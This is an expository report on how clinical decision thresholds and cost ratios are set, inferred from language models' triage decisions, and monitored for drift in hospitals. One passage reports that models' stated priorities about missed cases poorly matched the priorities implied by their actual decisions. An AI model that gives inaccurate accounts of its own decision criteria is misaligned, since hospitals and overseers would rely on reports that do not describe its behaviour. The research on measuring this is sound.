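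A fixed cut-off still implies a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm, and that ratio depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that lowering a device's cut-off slightly would flag another 1% of healthy patients and another 0.5% of those with the disease. In a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the change would add 8 false alarms and find 1 more case, so the existing cut-off is right if a missed case is 8 times as bad as a false alarm. In a clinic where only 50 of every 1,000 have it, the same change would add 9.5 false alarms and find 0.25 more cases, so the existing cut-off is right only if a missed case is 38 times as bad as a false alarm.

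In general, if the slope is the extra sensitivity gained for each unit of extra false-alarm rate:

Implied cost ratio = (odds against the disease) / slope

A clinic with fewer cases and the usual 8:1 ratio would want a stricter cut-off than the manufacturer's but could not set one.

### Thresholds learned from past practice

Many intensive care units use software that warns of sepsis, and *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) notes that developers train such systems on past patients. If the training records count a patient as a positive case because doctors treated them, the model learns to predict treatment, and it learns the doctors' threshold along with their mistakes.

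Suppose half of a hospital's doctors would give antibiotics to a patient with a 12% risk of infection, and the other half would wait. A model trained on their prescriptions would give this patient a score of 50%. If a developer then sets the software to recommend antibiotics at scores above 50%, it will start recommending them at a 12% risk of infection. That threshold implies that leaving an infection untreated is about seven times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics, though the developer may believe that the software treats the two errors as equally bad.

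Training on diagnoses avoids some of this, but doctors record diagnoses mostly for patients they chose to test. For sepsis, the two kinds of label overlap because researchers often count an order for antibiotics and blood cultures as evidence of suspected infection.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers the public's health questions, in January 2026 and within weeks reported about 40 million daily users. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published the first independent safety test of the product in *Nature Medicine* that February, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes their method. They wrote 60 scenarios, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgently each patient needed care, so the test in effect held the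 product to guideline thresholds. The researchers ran each scenario under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a friend played down the symptoms.

In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians did. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well. In one asthma scenario, its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting.

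It also erred in the other direction, sending roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Both errors can occur in one system because seeing a doctor next week and going to an emergency department tonight are separate decisions. A system can have a low threshold for recommending an appointment and a high one for recommending emergency care.

The 52% comes from very few scenarios. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that only four scenarios were unambiguous emergencies. Two described worsening asthma and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma cases and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases, or 33 of 64 overall. An emergency physician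 who reviewed answers for the paper didn't agree that the asthma patients had to go to an emergency department at once.

### Recovering a model's cost ratio

A system may miss emergencies because it fails to recognise them, or because it recognises them but its threshold for acting is too high. In July 2026, Khurram Yamin, Christopher Kelly, Bryan Wilder and Eric Horvitz tried to separate these explanations in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They couldn't query the version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy's team had tested, so they studied GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, and five others. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning (how much it works through a problem before answering), for a total of 18 configurations.

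For each case, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same case and asked only whether the patient should go to an emergency department. Separating the questions stopped the model from adjusting its probability to fit a decision it had already made. The researchers therefore had the model's risk estimate for each case, which hospital records usually lack for doctors.

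They then looked for the cost ratio that best explained the yes-or-no answers. Let p be the model's stated probability, M the cost of a missed emergency and N the cost of an unnecessary visit. In its simplest form, the statistical model is:

Log-odds of recommending emergency care = p × M − (1 − p) × N

The two answers are equally likely (log-odds of zero) when p equals N/(M + N), the usual treatment threshold. The sizes of M and N determine how sharply the answers change around it. With M = 5 and N = 1, the threshold is 17%, and at a stated probability of 25% the model recommends emergency care 62% of the time. With M = 20 and N = 4, the threshold is the same, but the model recommends emergency care 88% of the time at that probability. The researchers report only the ratio of M to N.

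All 18 configurations ranked patients well. Their AUROCs were at least 0.95 on the 576 cases from the original test, which included the 64 emergencies, and ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 when the researchers added textbook cases and counted borderline patients as emergencies.

The default cost ratios, by contrast, varied widely, both between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A hospital that switches to a newer model, or lowers the reasoning level to save money, may therefore change its triage threshold unintentionally. On the original cases, the other models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies at their default ratios and high reasoning, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. ChatGPT Health caught 48%, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

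### Why a safe-looking ratio can still miss emergencies

Every default ratio the researchers recovered weighted missed emergencies more heavily than unnecessary visits. This is hard to reconcile with a product that missed half of its emergencies, especially if it ran on one of the same models.

Poor calibration may be part of the answer. The researchers calculated each default from the model's own probabilities, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model recommends emergency care whenever it states a probability of 17% or more, which gives an apparent ratio of 5:1. If half of the patients it rates at 17% actually need emergency care, its effective threshold is 50% and its effective ratio is 1:1. The recovered ratio would then make the model look far more cautious than it is.

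A hospital can correct for this if clinicians review a modest number of local cases. They choose a target ratio, say 5:1, and the hospital then tries different cut-offs on the model's stated probabilities:

| Cut-off | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary visits | Total cost at 5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 20% | 5 | 12 | 37 |
| 30% | 9 | 6 | 51 |

In this invented example, the hospital should use a threshold of 20%, although 17% would be right for a perfectly calibrated model. The correction works only while the relationship between the model's probabilities and patients' outcomes stays the same, so the hospital has to repeat it from time to time.

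### Stating the ratio in the prompt

The July study also tested whether a prompt could change the threshold. The researchers told each model how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary visit, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and then estimated the ratio it had applied from its new decisions.

GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely across most of the range when they used reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to the ratio and kept recommending emergency care at low probabilities. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always shifted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, particularly at extreme ratios. Stating the threshold as a probability instead of a ratio gave similar results.

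Giving GPT-5-mini with reasoning a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 raised the share of emergencies it sent to the right place by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary visits. Lowering a threshold usually adds some false alarms, so the instruction may also have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities.

The threshold doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's advice. GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have identified more emergencies than the product did at the same false-alarm rate, so changing the threshold alone would not have closed the whole gap. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the product's hidden instructions or safeguards, either of which could have affected its advice. For most models, a single threshold reproduced 80% to 100% of decisions, leaving up to a fifth unexplained.

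### The effect of the answer format

Some of the variation comes from how researchers ask the question. In the original test, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department now), and was told not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 scenarios to six newer models in four formats. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four clear emergencies.

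| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Single letter | 21% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 50% |

In the last row, every under-triaged answer was scored as category C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the answers were more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to test their blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to an emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't test. Two of the six models also scored the answers and had to reduce this advice to one letter.

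Requiring models to answer with a letter could also make them less likely to recommend emergency care. In an earlier experiment by the same team with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when they could answer freely. When they had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose D (emergency care) 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. Two Claude models chose D every time.

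A language model's implied threshold therefore depends on the model, the question and the permitted answers. A hospital whose software offers nurses four answer buttons should test the model with those four answers. It should also decide how to handle conditional advice, which made up 60% of the free-text answers. A patient with a glucose meter can act on "go if your reading is above 250", but a triage form may have no field for it.

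### What models report about their own priorities

Asking a model for its cost ratio would be much simpler than inferring it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether the answer would be accurate, using four diagnostic problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

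Deferral adds a third cost, D. Diagnosing the condition has an expected cost of (1 − p) × N, where N is now the cost of a false diagnosis, and ruling it out has an expected cost of p × M. Deferring is the best choice when D is smaller than both, which is when p lies between:

D / M and 1 − D / N

With M = 5, N = 1 and D = 0.3, a model should defer when its probability estimate is between 6% and 70%. If D falls to 0.05, the range widens to between 1% and 95%, which covers nearly every patient. In several of the problems, models deferred almost every time, so their implied D was close to zero, and they would be very safe but of little use to a hospital.

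The researchers compared each model's decisions with those implied by the costs it reported and with those implied by costs fitted to its behaviour. The last column shows how well the fitted costs explained decisions when the prompt also included the true probability of disease.

| Model | Costs it reported | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
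| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions, but the reported costs did badly even without that comparison. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they predicted decisions worse than choosing among the three options at random. The models generally rated a missed case as worse, relative to a false diagnosis, than their decisions implied. A vendor could seriously mislead a hospital by advertising the priorities its model reports.

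Giving a model the true probability also changed the penalties implied by its decisions. The models deferred less, as if the penalty for deferral had increased. A developer who adds a risk score to a prompt to improve the model's estimates may therefore also change its threshold.

Giving the models a cost ratio to apply only partly worked. They usually moved in the right direction, but some stopped short of the target and others overshot it. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did so more often than any other model. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target most often.

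The probability a model states may not be the one it uses to decide. To see how much this would matter, the researchers added random errors of about 10% to the stated probabilities, and the typical recovered ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. Because these errors were random, the check doesn't rule out that a model consistently states lower probabilities than it acts on.

### Open models that respond to the number

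In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (September 2026), Star Liu and colleagues tested four smaller models that anyone can download, two from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family. Each model read 768 descriptions of women from a public diabetes dataset and classified each woman's risk of developing the disease as high or low. The researchers stated the cost ratio in three equivalent ways.

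The main test compared each model's answers when the prompt described one error as 2 times as bad as the other and when it described it as 20 times as bad. Raising the ratio should make the model more likely to answer "high" if the worse error is a missed case, and less likely if it is a false alarm. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed, the larger Qwen and the larger Llama with the original phrasing. In most of the others, raising the ratio shifted the answers in the same direction regardless of which error was described as worse. With a different phrasing, the larger Qwen became less likely to answer "high" when the prompt called a missed diagnosis "20-fold more serious" than an unnecessary alert, instead of 2-fold.

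The researchers could estimate a patient's risk from the models' internal activity about as accurately as with a conventional statistical model. They could also tell from that activity which error the prompt had called worse, but the smaller models made little use of this information when they answered.

When the prompt gave no ratio, all four models tended to answer "high". The larger Llama flagged 93% of the women who developed diabetes and 53% of those who did not, while the smaller Qwen flagged 98% and 72%. A clinic that switched from the Llama to the Qwen would find 5 more of every 100 future cases and raise 19 more false alarms per 100 women who would not develop diabetes.

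### Why the results differ

Reasoning probably accounts for much of the difference between these studies. Liu and colleagues took the model's answer from the first word it would produce, so it could not reason before answering. In the July study, models without reasoning also responded poorly, except GPT-5.4. The models also differed in size, and those in the May study were older than most of those tested in July.

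The instructions also differed. The July prompt included the two costs, a statement that the model had training in decision analysis, and an instruction to minimise the expected cost, which together nearly specify the method. Liu and colleagues asked for a risk category, and one could object that a woman's risk of diabetes stays the same however bad it would be to miss it. Some of the apparent failures may therefore come from models answering the question as written, though this wouldn't explain why some models moved in the wrong direction.

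The studies also measure different things, so a model could pass one of these tests and fail another. Liu and colleagues checked whether answers moved the right way and in the right order, but not whether they moved far enough. The studies by Yamin's teams estimated a ratio, and the May study also had to estimate a penalty for deferral, which gave models another way to respond to a prompt.

A hospital can ask the model only for a probability and apply the cut-off in ordinary software, so that it doesn't rely on the model to follow a ratio. The July study suggests this as an alternative to prompting. The approach requires the model to rank patients well, and nearly all the evidence suggests that current models do. It also lets an auditor read the cut-off. But the hospital gets a yes or no where it might have had conditional advice, so the approach suits narrow decisions better than open-ended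 ones.

### Which guideline thresholds models apply

Open-ended advice can imply many thresholds, such as one for each blood test, scan and drug in a plan for a patient with chest pain. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a November 2026 study from Google Research, compared whole plans with the guidance in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. A language model graded each plan from 1 (a dangerous error) to 4 (matches the guidance or is an acceptable alternative). The model's grades matched physicians' grades for 89% of AI-written plans in a sample of 200.

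The models tested apply US guideline thresholds more readily than those of other countries. On paired cases where US and international guidance differ, Google's Gemini models did 11 percentage points better on the US versions. Some used British terms and referred to the National Health Service while applying US criteria. Giving the models the right regional guideline raised their score on international cases by 19 points. The models also tended to follow recommendations that had since been replaced, so a UK hospital that asks a model to "follow the guidelines" may get advice based on outdated US ones.

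The study then tested whether AI advice helped doctors. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases, then read an AI recommendation and could revise their plans. The share of plans graded 4 rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Grades improved for 25.5% of the plans and fell for 3%. Some of the gain could have come from a second look, because no comparison group revised its plans without AI. More than half of the cases also involved hospital or specialist care, which these physicians don't normally provide.

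### Whether scoring omissions rewards extra testing

Most of the improvement came from adding things that the physicians had left out, and a grading scheme that punishes omissions will reward that. Every such scheme contains its own cost ratio. Suppose a test has a probability q of being on the grader's list. If leaving out a listed test costs O points and including an unlisted one costs E points, a system that wants the best score should include the test whenever q is greater than:

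E / (E + O)

If the score penalizes an omission ten times as heavily as an unneeded test, the system should include any test with at least a 9% chance of being on the list. If the score doesn't penalize unneeded tests, the system should include every test that could conceivably be on the list. Developers who train or select models by such a score will lower the models' testing thresholds, even if no clinician wanted that.

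The Google study doesn't go that far. Its grading scale penalizes ordering a test too early, and the graders judged that revision had added an inappropriate test or treatment to only 4% of plans. But the researchers warn that their scoring may reward exhaustive, checklist-style answers. They note that physicians with limited time spread tests over several visits and ration the less useful ones, whereas a model can list them all without that constraint.

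Other studies suggest that models do recommend more care than doctors. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarises a comparison published in *NEJM AI* in which models and treating physicians considered the same 200 cases. The tests and referrals that the models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'. The difference is smaller for some decisions, such as ordering scans. In *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases*, which used the records of 100 hospital admissions, clinicians ordered an average of 1.41 scans per patient, compared with 1.54 for Llama 3 and 1.83 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, both now old models. Claude's choices matched the radiology guidelines more often than the clinicians' did, so some of its extra scans may have been worthwhile.

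Doctors in a study of a cancer clinic noticed the same tendency in one small model, gpt-oss-20b. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* reports that the model recommended further scans for several patients and never recommended palliative care.

Models may be able to avoid unnecessary tests without doing so by default. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports on a study in which chatbots recognised tests that patients didn't need, but had difficulty where experts disagreed. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a system, designed to choose tests in sequence, that improved accuracy at lower cost. A model that gives no weight to a test's price or inconvenience in effect sets the harm of testing (T in the 1980 formulas) to zero, but a developer can tell it to use a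 higher figure.

Even a practical limit, such as a short visit, can make a model more selective. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), models revised physicians' priorities for a check-up. With one of the prompts, they rated about ten services as high priority for one patient when the visit was long and about five when it was short.

None of these comparisons shows whether the extra tests were wasted. Emergency doctors test too many patients at low risk of a heart attack and too few at high risk, so a model that orders more tests could be testing high-risk patients the doctors miss or adding more unnecessary tests. To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients for whom only the model recommended tests and count how many turned out to be ill. The distinction already matters for patients because a model's advice can change their treatment. In *Does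 LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics changed their prescribing for more than half of their patients after reading a model's feedback.

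## Detecting drift from the intended threshold

Drift is a change over time that moves the threshold a system applies away from the one its owners intended. A hospital can set its software to a 5:1 cost ratio in January and find by December that the software applies a different one, although nobody has changed the settings. Detecting drift requires a written record of the intended threshold.

The record should give the intended cost ratio, the cut-off that follows from it, the risk model and its version, and the date. An auditor who finds only "16.7%" in a settings file can't tell whether someone derived it from a 5:1 ratio or picked it because it produced a manageable number of alerts. The auditor also can't tell which model the number belongs to, which mattered a great deal for the old 7.5% statin cut-off. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*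 recommends that every release have a locked model version and a record of the data and software behind it. Developers should reassess the system's performance whenever someone retrains the model, changes a threshold or alters how data reach it.

The hospital also has to store the probability that the software calculated for each patient. Ordinary audit logs record activity in patients' charts, but not what an AI system did. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard log called MedLog, which stores the model version, its inputs and output, the clinician's response and, where possible, what happened to the patient. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored their AI tools after installing them in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously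 for drift.

### How a threshold moves

Suppose a hospital intends a missed case to count as 5 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, so the cut-off is 1/6, or 16.7%. The model was well calibrated when it was installed, but it now displays twice the true risk for patients near the cut-off. A patient with a displayed risk of 16.7% has a true risk of 8.3%, and the odds against disease are 11 to 1. The unchanged cut-off now implies that a missed case is 11 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. To get back to 5:1, the hospital has to recalibrate the model or raise the displayed cut-off to 33.3%. If the model instead displayed half the true risk, the 16.7% cut-off would correspond to a true risk of 33.3%, a ratio of only 2:1.

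Changes in the patients can cause this. If a vaccine makes a disease half as common, but people still arrive with the same ages and symptoms, a model that relies on them will keep producing the old probabilities, which are now too high. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a UK model of cardiovascular risk began to over-predict slightly as the disease became less common. New laboratory equipment can have a similar effect, as *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* points out.

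Calibration can even change within a patient's stay. Noori and colleagues used MedLog to monitor BEACON, a system that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 18% when the last blood test was less than 2 hours old and 1% when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so the model had partly learned to associate recent tests with danger. With a 16.7% cut-off, a patient with the average predicted risk would have triggered an alert just after a test but not a day later. BEACON's developers had looked for this problem beforehand but found only a minor effect, because they had excluded time points with missing measurements.

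Vendors can also move a threshold by updating the model. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of radiology AI devices approved in the United States, 44.9% of which had received software updates. An update that improves a model's ranking of patients can still change its probabilities, so that a cut-off chosen for the old version corresponds to a different level of risk. With language models, changing the reasoning setting may be enough to shift the threshold.

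When a guideline changes, software may drift from the intended threshold without any change to its code. For example, a system that still recommends statins at 7.5% risk on the old equations no longer matches current US guidance.

Staff sometimes raise the threshold themselves to cut the number of alerts. Raising it from 16.7% to 25% lowers the ratio from 5:1 to 3:1, but the person who does it may be thinking only about the number of alerts. There can be good reasons for such a change. In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped sending them. Staff should record in writing that no predicted risk is high enough to trigger an alert during that hour.

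Retraining on clinicians' overrides is harder to spot because the threshold setting doesn't change. Suppose the threshold is 16.7%, doctors dismiss most alerts for patients between 16.7% and 25%, and a developer retrains the model to treat every dismissed alert as a mistake. The new model gives such patients low scores, so alerts begin at what the old model scored as 25%. The probabilities may have improved if the doctors had seen signs that the old model missed, but if they were merely busy, the new model reproduces a local habit.

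### Why a steady number of alerts proves nothing

Hospitals can easily count alerts, but they can learn little about the threshold from the count. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients a month and flags 150, of whom 40 have the disease. The disease then becomes half as common, but the patient data the model uses don't change, so its estimates are now twice the patients' true risk. It still flags 150 patients a month, but only 20 of them have the disease, and the implied ratio has risen from 5:1 to 11:1.

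The hospital could detect the problem by calculating net benefit. At the intended ratio, net benefit has fallen from (40 − 110/5)/1,000, or 0.018, to (20 − 130/5)/1,000, or −0.006, so the hospital would do better to ignore every alert.

The number of flagged patients can also change while the threshold stays the same. During an outbreak, a well-calibrated model flags more patients because more of them are at risk.

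Net benefit also cannot show on its own whether the threshold has moved, because it combines results for everyone the system flags. It can fall because the disease has become rarer, even if the cut-off still corresponds to a true risk of 16.7%. The same is true of positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the condition. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* that this share had fallen for an algorithm the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. A higher proportion of the flagged veterans were therefore false alarms, but one would need to look at the marginal patients to find out whether the implied threshold had moved.

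### Checking patients near the cut-off

The most direct check is to count how many patients with displayed risks close to the cut-off, say from 14% to 20%, had the disease. If the model is well calibrated, about 22 of 131 such patients should have it. If only 11 do, the true risk at the cut-off is about 8% and the implied ratio is about 11:1. This check requires stored probabilities and reliable outcome data.

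A hospital can run the same check continuously with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a version that compares how well two hypotheses explain the latest outcomes, one that the model is calibrated and one that it isn't. In a simple form, with the second hypothesis being that true risk is half the displayed risk, each patient updates a running score:

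New score = max(0, old score + ln(chance of this outcome if risk has halved / chance if the displayed risk is right))

At a displayed risk of 16.7%, each patient without the disease adds ln(0.917/0.833), or about 0.1, to the score, and each patient with it subtracts about 0.7. While the model is calibrated, one patient in six has the disease, which is enough to keep bringing the score back towards zero. If the true risk is 8.3%, only one in twelve does, and the score rises. With an alarm limit of 4, the chart would then signal after about 100 patients near the cut-off, on average.

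Checks that average over all patients are easier to run because they use more data, but they can miss errors in small groups. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues monitored a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. It predicted too many absences for most of the day but too few in the evening, when it predicted that 31.7% of patients would be absent and 58.5% were. Evening appointments were 0.07% of the records, so they barely affected the overall figures. Averaged checks can also flag errors at very high risks, where every reasonable threshold leads to the same advice.

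### When treatment hides the outcome

All these checks assume that the hospital can see what would have happened without the system, but often it can't, because the system's advice changes the outcome. Suppose a well-calibrated model predicts deterioration, and patients just above the cut-off have a 16.7% risk without treatment. Doctors treat them, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. The hospital then observes a rate of 8.3%, the same rate it would see if the model had started to predict twice the true risk. If the hospital lowers the model's predictions to match, these patients will fall below the cut-off and lose the treatment that was protecting them.

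Looking at patients just below the cut-off helps distinguish the two explanations. The table assumes that doctors treat everyone above the cut-off and nobody below it.

| Situation | Rate just below | Rate just above |
|---|---|---|
| Good calibration, treatment prevents half | 17% | 8% |
| Model doubles the risk, treatment has no effect | 8% | 8% |
| Model doubles the risk, treatment prevents half | 8% | 4% |

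The outcome rate just below the cut-off shows how well the model is calibrated there, and the drop in that rate at the cut-off shows the effect of treatment. But doctors also treat some patients below the cut-off, usually the ones who look sickest. Those left untreated are then healthier than average, so the model seems to overestimate risk when it doesn't. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses this problem for a system that predicts septic shock.

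In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated how doctors' responses to a model's predictions affect efforts to monitor it. The model predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. When doctors act on its predictions, high-risk patients do better than predicted, so the model's warnings look less accurate than they are and its low-risk predictions look more accurate. A monitor that ignored this effect was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, partly because the apparent accuracy of warnings had already dropped when the model went into use, but it was among the slowest in some other situations. The best of the methods that corrected for the effect looked for overconfident predictions in particular groups of patients. When this method uses ordinary records, it assumes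 that they contain everything that influenced treatment.

A hospital can avoid that assumption by deciding at random whether some patients get the intervention. This is most defensible for marginal patients, who have little to gain or lose either way. But randomising didn't always speed up detection in the simulations.

With diagnostic tools, treatment usually doesn't change the diagnosis, but nobody investigates the patients the software clears. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal. Without this check, a hospital whose system has become less sensitive will see fewer alerts and may not learn about the missed cases for months.

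### How long a shift takes to detect

*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* tested its model on 2,625 patients admitted to a hospital over three months, of whom 86 deteriorated. If 5% of the patients at a similar hospital were near a 16.7% cut-off, that would be about 44 patients a month. The table shows how many patients near the cut-off the hospital would need for an 80% chance of detecting a shift, using a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

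| Displayed risk compared with true risk | True risk at the cut-off | Implied ratio | Patients needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 13.3% | 6.5:1 | 930 | 21 months |
| 1.5 times | 11.1% | 8:1 | 320 | 7 months |
| 2 times | 8.3% | 11:1 | 134 | 3 months |

These times assume that the shift happens all at once and that the hospital learns every outcome immediately. If the hospital has to wait 30 days for each outcome, every figure rises by a month. A drift from 5:1 to 6.5:1 could then last nearly two years before one hospital had good evidence of it. It would matter less, though, because it changes the advice for fewer patients.

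Tests that use every patient can be faster. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) simulated a test that sorts patients into ten risk groups. The test detected overconfident predictions in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients, which this hospital admits in about ten weeks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) reports an average delay of 1,919 observations in detecting a shift that began in part of the data and spread. Its monitor also signals when calibration improves, so someone has to look at the data before acting on a signal.

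Checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more common. Checking the grouped test's results ten times at the usual 5% level raised the chance of at least one false alarm to 21%. Requiring stronger evidence at each check lowered it to 3%. Small groups also cause false alarms. In Bern, a chart comparing BEACON's accuracy for men and women briefly crossed its warning line, probably because each 18-day period contained so few patients.

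A monitor thus has its own threshold, and whoever sets it has to weigh late alarms against needless investigations. *KAISEN* (2026) tested three alarm limits on models for diabetes and sepsis. The strictest limit produced no false alarms, but the average delay rose from 1.25 to 5.25 monitoring periods. Two of the six simulated shifts went undetected at every limit.

Hospitals that use the same model could detect small shifts sooner by combining their data. The veterans' algorithm produces more than 5 million observations a year, enough to reveal a small change quickly. But pooling would hide a shift at a single hospital, so each hospital would still have to check its own patients.

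### Checks that don't wait for outcomes

One check that can warn of drift within days compares the model's inputs or predictions with those from an earlier period. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks. They compared each 14-day period with the data used to build the model. The method detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and these changes had made the model less accurate for some groups of patients. It also detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, but none when they analysed the pandemic period as a whole.

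This method can't detect the drift from 5:1 to 11:1 if the disease has become rarer but the patients look the same. It can also raise an alarm over a change that doesn't affect the threshold. An alarm is a reason to check outcomes early, but the threshold may have drifted without one.

After a software update, a hospital can rerun a fixed set of test cases. For a conventional risk model, staff can check which patients get different advice from the old and new versions. For a language model, they can re-estimate the cost ratio with the method in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. That study used all 1,248 of its case descriptions to estimate each ratio, including those on which physicians were unsure, because comparing a model's decisions with its own probabilities doesn't require a correct answer. If the old version recommended emergency care at stated probabilities of 17% or higher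 and the new one does so only at 30% or higher, the apparent ratio has fallen from about 5:1 to 2.3:1.

The method fails if the update changes both the model's stated probabilities and the level at which it acts. A new version that doubles both would send the same patients to hospital but appear to have a much lower ratio. The set should therefore include cases whose answers clinicians have agreed on, so that the hospital can also check calibration. It should also contain many cases near the cut-off, which reveal the most about the ratio. Even a good set can't reveal a change in the hospital's own patients. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating all the tests done before the original installation whenever developers refine a model.

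Reviewing overrides can show where clinicians and the system disagree. If doctors begin to reject many alerts just above the cut-off, the implied threshold may have fallen. But Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the number of alerts grows, so fatigue could produce the same pattern. In Vietnam, Noori and colleagues logged alerts from a system that monitors tetanus patients through wearable sensors. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients, perhaps because the danger was already obvious. For one patient, they dismissed or doubted five alerts that came less than six hours before the disease reached its most severe stage. A reviewer who counted those five as false alarms would have raised the threshold for the wrong reason.

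Override records also miss disagreements in which a doctor treats a patient for whom the system gave no alert, because there is nothing to override. Unless the hospital records those decisions too, it will collect evidence only for raising the threshold.

### The clinician and the system together

Clinicians decide on treatment after seeing the system's advice, so the clinician and the system together have their own operating point. Suppose a system flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of well ones. Doctors treat 70% of the sick patients it flags and 40% of the well ones. They also treat 20% of the sick patients it misses and 5% of the well patients it doesn't flag. The joint sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%, and the joint false-alarm rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 12%. If tired doctors begin treating only half of the sick patients it flags, joint sensitivity drops to 47%, and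 testing the software alone would not detect the change.

One proposed safeguard, called selective prediction, is for the system to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians decided on treatment for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, COPD or a combination of them. They treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the AI's predictions was likely to mislead. One group saw all the predictions, while the other saw a message in place of the misleading ones, saying that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was unreliable.

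| | Correct decisions | Needed treatment missed | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

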